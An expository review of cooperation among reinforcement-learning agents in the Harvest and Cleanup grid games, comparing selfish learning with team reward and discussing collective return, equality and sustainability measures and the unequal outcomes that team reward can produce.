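# Collective return under team reward in Harvest and Cleanup: the gains, their conditions and their distribution

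## The two games, the team reward and how outcomes are measured

Researchers use two computer games, Harvest and Cleanup, to study cooperation among learning agents. A small group of agents, five in many experiments and twelve in some, moves around a two-dimensional grid and collects apples worth one point each. In Harvest, agents that pick apples too fast destroy the stock. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them no points. Agents that each learn to maximise their own points usually do badly in both games. An obvious remedy is to reward every agent with the group's total instead of its own points, and groups trained this way often collect several times as many apples. However, the size of the gain varies a good deal with the version of the game, and some agents may collect nothing even when the group's total is large.

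### Learning in a group

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step an agent receives an observation (here, a window of the grid around its position), takes an action such as stepping forward, turning or firing a beam, and receives a numerical reward. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one run of the game. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In these experiments a neural network stores the policy, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely.

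With several agents, the setting becomes a partially observable Markov game, in which the next state of the grid depends on every agent's action and each agent sees only part of the grid. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, brought Harvest into deep reinforcement learning and introduced most of the measures still in use. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added Cleanup. In both papers, each agent learns separately from its own experience. This makes learning harder because the other agents are changing their policies at the same time, so behaviour that earned reward earlier in training may later fail.

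### Restraint and provision

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player makes a single choice between two options labelled "cooperate" and "defect". A sequential social dilemma spreads the choice over hundreds of steps, and the individual actions have no such labels, so researchers have to decide which patterns of behaviour count as cooperation or defection. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) defines cooperation in Harvest as leaving apples alone where few remain, and defection as taking the last ones or zapping an agent that has not defected.

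The two games represent two kinds of dilemma. Harvest is a common-pool resource, like a fishery or a pasture. The resource already exists, it is hard to keep anyone out, and whatever one agent takes is gone for the rest. Cleanup is a public good, like an irrigation channel that needs yearly maintenance. Somebody has to do the work of providing it, and everyone then benefits whether or not they helped. An agent in Harvest therefore has to learn when and where to hold back, while an agent in Cleanup has to learn to carry out a long series of unrewarded actions in another part of the map.

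### The rules of Harvest

An agent collects an apple by stepping on it. At each time step, an apple can regrow in the emptied cell, with a probability that depends on how many uneaten apples lie within two squares of it. If there are none, the probability is zero, so a patch that agents have picked clean stays empty until the episode ends, usually after 1000 steps, and the map resets. The probabilities differ between versions of the game. Much recent work uses those from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast reimplementation of several such games.

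| Uneaten apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues, 2017 | Hughes and colleagues, 2018 | Guo and colleagues, *SocialJax* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The average wait for a cell to refill is one divided by the probability. In the 2017 version, a cell with a single neighbour waits 100 steps and a cell in a dense patch waits 10. In *SocialJax*, the waits are 1000 and 40 steps. Thinning a patch to one apple is therefore a much worse mistake in the newer version, even though the patch can still regrow. Raw returns from the two versions are not comparable.

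The layout of the map also matters. On the 2018 maps, the apples form loosely linked regions, and a group has to spare the apples that connect them to harvest sustainably. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant named HarvestPatch, which separates the patches completely so that each survives or dies out independently. It calls the last apple in a patch the "endangered apple". *SocialJax* has three maps that recur in later experiments. Harvest Open has no inner walls. Harvest Closed has two rooms with one entrance each, which a single agent can guard. In Harvest Partnership, each room has two entrances, so guarding a room takes two agents.

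### The rules of Cleanup

Cleanup splits the map into an orchard and a river. Pollution appears in the river at random, and the dirtier the river, the slower apples grow. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, give the growth rule explicitly. With the settings they used for learning agents it comes to

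growth probability = 0.03 × (0.32 − f) / 0.32,

where f is the polluted fraction of the river. A spotless river gives the full 0.03 per step, a river that is 16% polluted gives half of that, and from 32% upwards nothing grows. A new unit of pollution appears with probability 0.5 at each step until the river reaches the threshold. To hold the river at any steady level below it, then, the group has to remove about one unit every two steps for as long as the game lasts.

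The cleaning beam reaches only a short distance, so an agent must walk out of the orchard to use it, and it cannot pick apples while it cleans. Training episodes in the original version begin with the river just past the threshold and an empty orchard, so no agent earns any reward until at least one has cleaned the river, which is itself unrewarded. Other versions make this easier or harder. In *SocialJax*, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps, while *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) includes one experiment in which the cleaning beam failed half the time.

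### The beam

Agents can also fire one of two types of beam at one another. The 2017 time-out beam, which *Gossip Agents* (2026) still uses, removes the agent it hits for 25 steps and changes nobody's score directly. The 2018 fining beam takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. The type of beam affects how the group's total should be interpreted. A time-out relieves the apple stock because the removed agent can't harvest. A fine lowers the total by 51 points without affecting the apples, so in games with fines the total can fall below zero early in training, when agents still fire at random.

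### How a Schelling diagram shows a dilemma

It is not obvious from the rules that these games are dilemmas, because a selfish agent might do best by harvesting gently. Nobody can work this out on paper for a game of 1000 steps, so researchers estimate it by simulation and plot the results on a chart named after the economist Thomas Schelling. They prepare cooperating and defecting policies and run the game with every possible mixture of the two. The chart shows how much one agent earns if it cooperates, C(x), and if it defects, D(x), when x of the other agents cooperate.

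Hughes and colleagues in 2018 set three conditions, which in this notation are, for N agents:

- All cooperating beats all defecting: C(N − 1) > D(0).
- Cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone: C(N − 1) > C(0).
- Defecting pays more than cooperating, D(x) > C(x), either when few others cooperate or when many do, or in both cases.

The literature calls an incentive to defect "fear" when few others cooperate, since the cooperator risks being exploited, and "greed" when many others cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same conditions to versions of the two games with hidden rules, played by large language models. There too, every team of five eventually exhausted the apples in the Harvest variant.

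Cleanup's problem is greed. The clearest numbers come from the 2025 study, in which 120 people played in groups of five. Hughes and colleagues sorted them afterwards into cooperators and defectors by how much they had cleaned. Cooperators in fully cooperating groups ate 372.2 apples on average, while a lone defector among four cooperators ate 465.5. Where nobody cooperated, each player ate 109.6, and a lone cooperator among defectors ate 150.0. So a player eats more by free riding when the others clean, but more by cleaning when nobody else does. Under these payoffs, a mixture of cleaners and free riders is stable, but a group where everyone or no one cleans is not. The payoffs don't determine which players clean.

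I would not carry the lone cleaner's advantage over to learning agents.

The human episodes began with a clean river and a full orchard, and even the players classed as defectors did some cleaning. In *SocialJax*, however, apples grow only when at least three agents cooperate, so an agent that cleans alone earns nothing. Greed still appears in the 2018 diagrams for learning agents and in those in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024).

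In Harvest, by contrast, Guo and colleagues found fear but no greed on all three *SocialJax* maps. An agent does better by cooperating as long as all the others cooperate, but better by defecting once some of them defect. On the Open map, one defector is enough to hurt everyone badly, because it eats the last apples that the others have learned to leave. On the Closed map, a lone defector strips one room and then has to find the entrance to the other, so serious damage takes more than one defector.

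These charts depend on which policies stand in for "cooperate" and "defect". In 2018 the researchers produced the two kinds of policy by changing the game, barring some Harvest agents from sparse areas and taking the cleaning beam away from some Cleanup agents. *SocialJax* instead uses agents trained on the group's total as cooperators and agents trained on their own points as defectors. Its diagrams therefore also show what happens when team-trained agents meet selfish ones. They cannot rule out a third policy that would do better than either.

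### The selfish objective and the team reward

Write rᵢ(t) for the reward that agent i collects at step t. A selfish learner is trained to maximise

Jᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t) ],

the expected sum of its own rewards, where the discount factor γ (typically 0.99) makes later rewards count slightly less. Under a team reward every agent receives the same signal, the sum of what all N agents collected, and maximises

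J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ rⱼ(t) ].

Some papers use the mean instead of the sum. Dividing the reward by N at every step also divides the value of every joint policy by N, so the best policy stays the same. The choice still affects training, because larger rewards produce larger learning updates and count for more relative to any exploration bonus. Settings tuned for the sum may therefore work badly with the mean.

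Switching from individual to team reward can change whether an agent eats an apple. Suppose an agent in a group of five stands next to the last apple of a patch. If it eats the apple, it gets 1 point and no more apples grow there. If it leaves the apple, four more will grow later, and each of the five agents is equally likely to pick any of them. Its expected private share is 4/5 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so a selfish learner eats the apple. The team gets 4 points if the agent leaves the apple and 1 if it eats it, so a team-reward learner leaves it. Perolat and colleagues state the underlying economic principle that people keep taking from a common resource as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their gain.

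If leaving an apple yields k later apples, a selfish agent in a group of N gains from restraint only when k is greater than N, while the team gains whenever k is greater than 1. The dilemma arises when k is between 1 and N, a range that widens as the group grows. Discounting makes later apples worth less. With γ = 0.99, four apples that arrive 50 steps later are worth about 2.4 to the team now, and if they take longer than about 138 steps, even a team-reward learner should eat. Restraint is also less valuable if somebody else might grab the apple first. If the chance of this is q, leaving the apple is worth (1 − q)k/N to a selfish agent. In a more fertile patch, with k = 8 and N = 5, that is 1.6 if everyone else holds back, which is more than the 1 from eating, but it falls below 1 once q exceeds 0.375. This is an example of fear, and it explains how Harvest can reward restraint among cooperators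 and still collapse. For the team, leaving the apple is worth (1 − q)k + q, which never drops below 1 when k is at least 1. Discounting aside, a greedy neighbour therefore gives a team-reward learner no reason to eat first, although the learner may collect fewer apples itself.

Suppose an agent misses one apple while cleaning the river, and its cleaning lets three more grow. The team gains two apples overall. If the five agents share the three new apples equally, the cleaner gets back 0.6 and ends up 0.4 worse off. An equal share is a generous assumption, since the cleaner is at the river while the others are in the orchard. If the others eat all three, the cleaner is one apple worse off and the team still gains two. The standard public-goods game in laboratory economics has the same structure. As Hughes and colleagues described in 2025, four players each decide how much to put into a pot,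 and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each token contributed returns 0.4 to the contributor and 1.6 to the group.

That arithmetic doesn't hold in Cleanup because of the pollution threshold. When pollution is far enough past the threshold, one act of cleaning produces no apples, so neither the team reward nor the selfish reward changes. Several agents have to clean for a while before the team reward rises.

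The team reward removes the conflict of interest but leaves a learning problem. An agent's reward now rises whenever any of its partners eats, whatever the agent itself was doing, so it is hard to work out which action by which agent caused a reward. This credit assignment problem gets harder with every agent added. A related failure is the lazy agent, which contributes little because it is rewarded for what others do. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues gave both problems as reasons for not using a group reward. They added that agents may not have access to everyone's rewards, for privacy reasons for example, and may overfit to the partners they trained with. Their main reason was that they wanted to know how cooperation can emerge among individuals, and using a shared reward would assume the answer. That is a fair reason to leave the team reward out of a study of altruism, but it has no bearing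 on how well the team reward works.

### Measuring the outcome

The usual measures start from the apples each agent collected and the fines it incurred, whatever signal it was trained on. Under a team reward, all agents receive the same signal, so comparing those signals would make the agents look perfectly equal. Let Rᵢ = Σₜ rᵢ(t) be agent i's own return over an episode of T steps.

**Collective return** is the sum of all agents' returns, U = Σᵢ Rᵢ, and per-capita return is U/N. Some papers report the first and others the second. The formula in the 2017 and 2018 papers also divides by the number of steps, T, so 300 apples in 1000 steps would appear as 0.3.

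**Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes:

E = 1 − ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ) / ( 2N Σᵢ Rᵢ ).

If five agents have returns of (100, 100, 100, 0, 0), six pairs of agents differ by 100. The double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 1200. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 300 = 3000, so the Gini coefficient is 0.4 and equality is 0.6. If all five agents have returns of 60, every difference is zero and equality is 1. Both groups collected 300 apples, so the team reward is the same for both.

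An equality score of 0.6 sounds moderate for a group in which two of five agents got nothing, partly because the scale does not reach zero in small groups. If one agent of five takes everything, equality is still 0.2. A common correction replaces N with N − 1 in the denominator, which extends the scale to zero and lowers the 0.6 to 0.5, so readers need to check which version each paper uses before comparing scores. The measure also ignores how much there was to share, so five agents with one apple each score a perfect 1. The formula becomes meaningless when fines push the total towards zero or below.

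**Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect rewards:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the mean time step at which agent i received a positive reward. A group that harvests evenly through 1000 steps scores about 500. One that strips the map in the first 200 steps scores around 100. The measure suits Harvest better than Cleanup, where a slow start at the river pushes the figure up without any restraint in the orchard. It also has no natural value for an agent that never eats, since such an agent has no tᵢ. The name invites confusion, too. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) reports a "Sustainability Index" that is really equality multiplied by collective return and contains no time at all.

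Other measures try to catch what the total misses. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) adds the return of the worst-off agent, and McKee and colleagues use the median return. Nash welfare, the product of all the returns, drops to zero as soon as one agent earns nothing. On the two groups above, the measures disagree:

| Measure | (100, 100, 100, 0, 0) | (60, 60, 60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|
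| Collective return | 300 | 300 |
| Per-capita return | 60 | 60 |
| Equality | 0.6 | 1 |
| Equality × collective return | 180 | 300 |
| Worst-off agent's return | 0 | 60 |
| Median return | 100 | 60 |

The median is higher for the unequal group because three of its five agents did well. It would have revealed the problem if three agents had done badly instead of two.

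## Selfish learners in the commons: Pérolat and colleagues, 2017

To test whether a team reward raises the group's total return, researchers usually compare that total with the one selfish learners reach in the same game. Pérolat and colleagues (2017) showed in detail how selfish learners behave in Harvest. Economic models predicted that self-interested users would ruin a common resource, yet many real communities manage their fisheries and pastures well. The researchers wanted to see how well selfish agents could manage a shared resource through trial and error alone, rather than to build agents that cooperate.

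### Twelve separate learners

The main experiment put twelve agents on a large map without inner walls. Each agent was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the discounted reward that will follow each available action. The agent took the action with the highest estimate, except when it acted at random to explore. All its actions were random at the start of training, and the random share fell gradually to 10%. The networks were tiny by later standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units.

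An agent saw 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It appeared blue in its own view and every other agent appeared red, so it could not recognise a particular neighbour by colour to return a favour or retaliate for a theft. It could step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire the 25-step time-out beam. Firing had no penalty beyond the time spent chasing and aiming. The agents could not send messages, so they could reach anything like an agreement only through movement and beams.

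Pérolat and colleagues first checked that a single agent could learn to harvest without using up the apples. They placed it on a small map where random movement sometimes wipes out every apple. Its returns rose steadily, and it learned a route close to the best possible one, leaving enough apples for the stock to regrow. A lone agent benefits from this restraint because it eats whatever it saves. The result suggests that the later collapse in the group experiment was not caused by an inability to learn restraint, although the group played on a much larger map.

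### Plenty, collapse and recovery

With twelve agents, training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues named naivety, tragedy and maturity.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random and eating whatever they stepped on, which was too slow and scattered to strip many patches. The group's total in this phase was close to the highest it ever reached. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. They also stopped firing the beam, because removing a neighbour gained them nothing when there were so many apples. Sustainability was already falling, but this had not yet reduced the total.

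From about episode 900, the apple stock collapsed within each episode. All twelve agents had become efficient at finding and eating apples, so the patches had no time to regrow. At the height of this phase, the apples were typically gone by around step 500. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. No single agent could have avoided this loss by harvesting less, since the other eleven would have eaten what it left.

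In Harvest, returns far below those of random play can mean that every agent has learned its part of the task well, whereas in an ordinary single-agent task they usually mean that the learning algorithm has failed. Selfish learners also scored below random play on one map in Melting Pot, a later collection of multi-agent games.

The group's total began to recover at about episode 1500. When apples are scarce, an agent that removes a rival can eat apples the rival would have taken, so firing the beam becomes worthwhile. The agents learned this first in nearly empty patches and then used the beam in increasingly rich ones. The group's total and its sustainability rose as time-outs increased, and both eventually slightly exceeded their starting levels. In episodes from this phase, the apple stock lasted to the end.

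The recovery came from the time-outs and did not require any agent to hold back for the sake of the group. Forty hits take away as much harvesting time as removing one agent for a whole 1000-step episode. Cutting the harvesting time of twelve agents to that of six would therefore take 240 hits per episode, about one every four steps. Pérolat and colleagues describe the outcome as the effective population falling below what the map could support.

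They also ran the game with the beam switched off. Final sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. So the late recovery in the main experiment depended on the beam and did not come from longer training alone.

The selfish agents' firing protected the stock, but they fired more than was best for the group. The researchers drew Schelling diagrams comparing agents that used the beam with agents that never did. After 3000 episodes, an agent earned more by using the beam, regardless of how many others did. The only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, was therefore for everyone to fire. Yet the average return was highest when seven agents never fired. An agent that gave up its beam at that stage could help the agents that still fired while hurting the others that did not.

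### Territory and unequal shares

In the next experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. Pérolat and colleagues gave it this advantage to see whether an agent would learn to keep others out of part of the map, and it did. The armed agent stayed within a small area, drove intruders away and kept a healthy stock of apples there. It moved around less and collected more apples than the other eleven. The unarmed agents shared the rest of the map, which was most of it, and generally left no apples there to regrow.

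Controlling a territory gives a selfish agent more reason to leave apples unpicked. In an open group, a selfish agent gains from leaving an apple only if this yields more than one later apple per member. An agent that can keep everyone else out eats nearly all the later apples, so it gains if there is more than one (ignoring discounting), just as a team does. Ownership and team reward thus both remove the reason to rush, but ownership shuts the other eleven agents out of the patch.

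To test exclusion among agents with equal abilities, Pérolat and colleagues gave all twelve the beam again and used maps with four regions. Three of the maps had the same number and arrangement of apples and differed only in their walls. Each region had a single entrance on the first map and two more on the second, while the third map had no inner walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the more unequal the returns were. A fourth map also had single entrances, but in one region the apples were closer together and so regrew faster.

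The researchers then picked the agent that did best in the first 1000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. On the plain map with single entrances, the other agents took a long time to catch up with it. On the map with one rich region, they never caught up. Where the regions had several entrances or no walls, an early lead brought no lasting advantage. All twelve agents had the same abilities, so the lead went to whichever happened to learn to guard a region first.

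These experiments link exclusion to inequality more directly than to sustainability. The walled maps isolate the effect of easy exclusion on equality quite cleanly. The evidence on sustainability comes mainly from the lone armed agent, whose own patch thrived while the rest of the map did not, so a territory can preserve part of a resource without preserving all of it.

People who share a resource also divide it by area. Pérolat and colleagues cite territorial lobster fisheries and laboratory games in which participants did the same. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Matrix* that the rules of long-lasting fisheries mostly cover where, when and how people may fish, rather than how much they may catch. Unlike the selfish learners, people can negotiate such rules and adjust them when somebody loses out.

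### Selfish learners in Cleanup

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, an algorithm in which one part of the network chooses actions and another predicts the return. Comparing the return with the prediction shows whether an action turned out better than expected. The selfish groups did not reach good outcomes in either game. A group that does no cleaning in Cleanup gets no apples, while even the greediest group in Harvest can eat the initial stock.

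Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) measured this baseline in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their selfish A3C agents reached a collective return of 89 in Cleanup, or about 18 per agent, and 485 in Harvest. For comparison, they listed the 2018 results of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for inequity-averse agents, which lose reward when their own earnings differ from those of others. Those agents also learned with A3C, so 89 was not the limit of what the algorithm could learn. In the successful Cleanup groups, two of the five agents did a lot of cleaning.

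Hughes and colleagues count cooperation among the earliest behaviours that agents learn in Cleanup, which suggests that selfish learners discover what cleaning does but still fail. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested whether selfish learners would keep cleaning once they knew how. They first trained one selfish learner alongside four partners that earned extra reward for matching how much it helped the group. If it stopped cleaning, they stopped too, and it soon ran short of apples, so it cleaned regularly. The researchers then put several copies of this learner in a game together, without the matching partners, and continued training. Cleaning and collective return both fell quickly, as selfish training moved the copies away from a policy that had worked for the group.

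Because selfish agents score so low in Cleanup, improvements there also look large when expressed as a ratio to the selfish score. In the figures Jaques and colleagues list, inequity aversion roughly tripled the selfish return in Cleanup and raised it by about half in Harvest, but the gain in points was smaller in Cleanup (186) than in Harvest (265).

### How the baseline moves

Selfish agents' score is a fair baseline only for agents that play the same version of the game, on the same map and with comparable training. The length of training can matter a lot. In the 2017 run, selfish learning would have looked harmless if Pérolat and colleagues had stopped at episode 800, disastrous if they had stopped at episode 1500, and fairly successful if they had stopped a few thousand episodes later.

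The recovery does not always happen. In *Gossip Agents*, ten selfish DQN agents with a time-out beam trained for 10,000 episodes. The return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50, while sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260. These agents had the same kind of beam as the 2017 agents and trained for far longer than those agents needed to recover. They also had a different map and a much narrower view, extending only five squares in each direction, and it is unclear which difference mattered. Agents that also earned reward for a good reputation collected more than 110 points each, which is over twice the final selfish return but only about 1.6 times its peak, so the size of the paper's main result depends on the choice of baseline.

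The type of beam probably matters as well. The 2018 beam fines its target but leaves it in the game, where it can keep eating apples. A selfish agent therefore has much less to gain from firing than it had in 2017, when a hit removed a competitor from the orchard. Fines can still protect the stock if some agent has a reason to impose them. Hughes and colleagues found that a single agent that disliked earning less than others could keep a Harvest group sustainable by fining greedy agents, although the group lost many points to the fines. Purely selfish agents lack that motive. In the five-agent Harvest runs of Eccles and colleagues, which also used fines, selfish groups did well early in training but then exhausted the apples earlier and earlier in each episode. By the end of training, they picked apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway for a group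 that harvests evenly.

Changing the walls can change the collective return even when the agents learn nothing further. In *Should I tear down this wall?*, Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2020) took agents already trained in a version of Harvest with apples in corner rooms and changed the walls 30 steps into an episode. The average collective return was 585 with the walls unchanged. Adding a wall where it was meant to help the group raised the return by 71, and adding one where it was meant to hurt lowered it by 99. Removing a randomly chosen wall raised it by about 13, so more enclosure did not always lead to more apples.

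The choice of which runs to count also affects the baseline. In some of Jaques and colleagues' Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's total was very high because four active harvesters put less pressure on the stock than five. Time-outs had relieved the stock in much the same way in the 2017 study. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs from their results, as Hughes and colleagues had done before them. Including them would have made the group seem to cooperate when one agent had merely failed to learn.

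The rules are still changing. In the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam, and an agent hit by the penalty beam loses 50 points and is removed for 25 steps. A selfish agent therefore has even less reason to clean than in the 2018 game, and more reason to attack.

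## Five agents rewarded for each other's apples: Jaques and colleagues, 2018

Before anyone tried a team reward in Harvest or Cleanup, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied a similar reward in a simpler kind of game. Their paper, *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, showed that two agents can be more likely to learn to cooperate if one of them values its partner's reward as well as its own. Jaques and colleagues then tried a similar reward on groups of five in Harvest and Cleanup. The groups collected more apples, but some agents in Cleanup ended up with none.

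### The argument from the stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. Foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does. Hunting pays 2 if both players hunt, but the stag gores a player who hunts alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer varied the cost of being gored. If a lone hunter gets −2, the payoffs (the row player's first) are:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
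|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Forage | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

When both players hunt or both forage, neither gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Hunting together is better for both, but it is risky. A selfish player who expects the partner to hunt with probability p earns 4p − 2 on average by hunting and 1 by foraging, so hunting is better only if p is above 0.75.

If the player instead maximises the mean of the two rewards, hunting alone counts as −0.5, because the partner still gets its mushrooms. Foraging while the partner hunts also counts as −0.5, because the partner is gored. Hunting is then the better choice whenever p is above 0.375, half the previous threshold.

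The general formula for the threshold is

p* = (m − g − α(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c),

where h is the payoff when both hunt, g the payoff for hunting alone, c the payoff for foraging while the partner hunts, and m the payoff when both forage. The weight α is the share of the partner's reward in the player's objective, from 0 for a selfish player to 0.5 for one that values both rewards equally. Since c is larger than g, the threshold falls as α rises.

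In the model, each player starts with a belief about its partner, makes the best choice given that belief, and updates the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both players start above their thresholds, both hunt, which makes each more confident that the other will hunt again. If both start below, they settle on foraging. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two selfish players both start above the threshold 6% of the time and both start below it 56% of the time. For two players that value the mean reward, the figures are 39% and 14%. With one player of each kind, they are 16% and 28%, so changing one player also improves the odds for the other.

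The shared reward makes the good outcome easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it, because two players with a full team reward can still keep foraging for mushrooms. When both forage, each gets a reward of 1, and if one switched to hunting alone, that reward would fall to −0.5.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents by trial and error. In the two-player matrix game, one agent with the shared objective helped almost as much as two. When five agents each played against all the others, one agent with that objective had little influence. In another five-player game, effort reduced a player's own reward, and the group's success depended on the player who made the least effort. Even when all five agents valued the group's average reward, they coordinated poorly on the best outcome.

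### Why Cleanup is harder than a stag hunt

A selfish player in a stag hunt has no reason to stop hunting stag while its partner does, so the only obstacle is the risk that the partner won't. In Cleanup, an agent does better by staying in the orchard while others clean, so a group of selfish learners may abandon a good outcome even after finding it. A change of reward therefore has to keep cleaning worthwhile throughout training, whereas in a stag hunt it only has to help the players reach the good equilibrium.

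Cleanup also requires a division of labour. Two successful hunters do the same thing and get the same payoff, so distribution is not an issue in the hunt. A closer comparison is the game of Chicken, which Hughes and colleagues use to illustrate a dilemma driven by greed alone. If players don't randomise their choices, its stable outcomes pair one cooperator with one defector, and the defector earns more. To maximise total apples in Cleanup, a group likewise needs some agents at the river and others in the orchard, and the total does not depend on whether they take turns.

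Both games are difficult partly because of exploration. In a grid version of the stag hunt, two agents had to step on the stag at the same moment, which they rarely did when moving at random. Making only one agent value the other's reward helped little, since the agent being chased usually learned to run away before the pair had hunted successfully. Cleanup has a similar obstacle when the river is so dirty that one act of cleaning produces no apples.

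The stag hunt is a better guide to Harvest, at least on the *SocialJax* maps, where Guo and colleagues found fear but no greed. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested a game called Harvest, but with different rules. Two agents pick plants that are worth 1 point to the picker when young and 2 points to both agents when ripe. An agent that waits for a plant to ripen therefore benefits even if its partner then picks it. In the Harvest game with apples, only the agent that eats an apple gets the point.

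### The experiment

The 2018 paper mainly tested a reward for influencing what other agents do. Jaques and colleagues put the test of shared reward in the supplement, as a comparison. They trained five agents with A3C, the same algorithm they used for their selfish groups. Each agent had its own network with a memory component, so its actions could depend on what it had seen earlier in the episode. Both games used the fining beam.

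Each agent was trained on

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) + η Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(t),

where rᵢ(t) is what agent i itself earned at step t, and η (the Greek letter eta) sets how much it values each point earned by the other four. With η = 0 the agent is selfish. With η = 1 it receives exactly the team reward. Above 1, it values a point more when another agent earns it. Valuing two rewards equally in the stag hunt, with α = 0.5, corresponds to η = 1.

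Jaques and colleagues searched for the best η between 0 and 2, along with the learning rate and the strength of a bonus that keeps agents trying varied actions. The best η was 0.85 in both games.

At η = 0.85, agents have nearly the same incentives as under a full team reward. In the earlier example of the last apple in a patch, leaving it so that k more grow is worth k(1 + 4η)/5, or 0.88k, to an agent in a group of five. The agent should therefore leave the apple if this yields at least two later ones, just as a full team-reward learner should. In the Cleanup example, where an agent misses one apple so that three more can grow, cleaning is worth 3η − 1, or 1.55, even if the other agents eat all three. Any η above one third would make that cleaning worthwhile.

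It is less clear why 0.85 did better than 1. Only η = 1 rewards agents for exactly the total number of apples collected. A slightly lower value may make learning easier, because it gives more weight to the agent's own apples, whose causes are easier to trace than those of the other four agents' apples. But Jaques and colleagues picked the values by random search, varying several settings at once, and did not report how return changed with η alone. The difference could be an accident of which combinations they tried. Later work with *SocialJax* varied the degree of sharing more systematically.

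Values of η well above 1 are likely to do harm. If two agents stand next to the same apple and η = 2, each gets 1 for eating it and 2 if the other eats it. Each then has a reason to leave it to the other, even when eating it would not damage the stock.

### How much the groups gained

The groups trained on shared reward reached a higher collective return than the selfish groups in both games. Jaques and colleagues show this only as learning curves, which combine the five best settings with five random seeds each (a seed fixes the random numbers in a training run). Their table of final scores lists 89 for the selfish groups in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest but has no entry for the groups trained on shared reward, so the paper gives no exact figure for the size of the gain.

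The curves may not show how a typical team-trained group performs, because they average the five best settings from a search. That average may also be lower than the score of the single best setting. Most of the paper's main learning curves use only the best setting for each method, so the two sets of curves show different selections of runs.

### Agents that earned nothing

Jaques and colleagues reported extremely low equality among the agents trained on shared reward. In every Cleanup run in their search that scored more than 20 points in total, at least one of the five agents finished with a return of zero or less. Twenty points is a low score, less than a quarter of what the selfish groups averaged.

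Fines could produce a return of zero or below, since a single hit cancels 50 apples, but agents trained on shared reward have a strong reason not to fire. With η = 0.85, a hit lowers the reward of the agent that fires by 1 point directly and by another 42.5 through its target's loss. Jaques and colleagues conclude that the groups settled on solutions in which some agents never received any reward.

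Under this training reward, the agents had almost no incentive to share apples. Suppose four agents eat 25 apples each while the fifth cleans and eats none. With η = 0.85, each eater's training reward is 25 + 0.85 × 75 = 88.75, and the cleaner's is 0.85 × 100 = 85, only about 4% less. The cleaner would gain 0.15 by eating an apple that another agent would otherwise have eaten, but it would lose more than that if leaving the river reduced the group's harvest by even one apple. With η = 1, all five agents would receive 100.

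The returns don't show what the agents that collected no apples were doing. One might have cleaned the river throughout while the others picked apples, and another might have been a lazy agent that did neither. A 2026 study of Cleanup measured each agent's cleaning as well as its apples, which makes it possible to distinguish these cases.

Jaques and colleagues also do not say how often an agent in a selfish Cleanup group earned nothing. Their search included values of η close to zero, so some of the unequal runs may have come from agents that were nearly selfish. The low equality at the best setting is still a serious drawback to the higher total, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the inequality the shared reward caused.

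### When a failed learner raises the total

An agent with no apples is harder to interpret in Harvest, where one agent's failure to learn to collect apples can raise the group's total. Researchers who choose settings by collective return may end up choosing the ones that most often produce such failures.

Jaques and colleagues discarded such runs, which can change a comparison a lot. Suppose a selfish group scores 480 in four runs and 900 in a fifth, in which one agent never eats. Its average is 564, so a rival method that scores 600 looks about 6% better. Without the fifth run, the selfish average is 480 and the rival looks 25% better. If the rival method had produced such a run instead, discarding it would have reduced the rival's advantage. Readers need to know how many runs were dropped for each method, but the paper does not report this.

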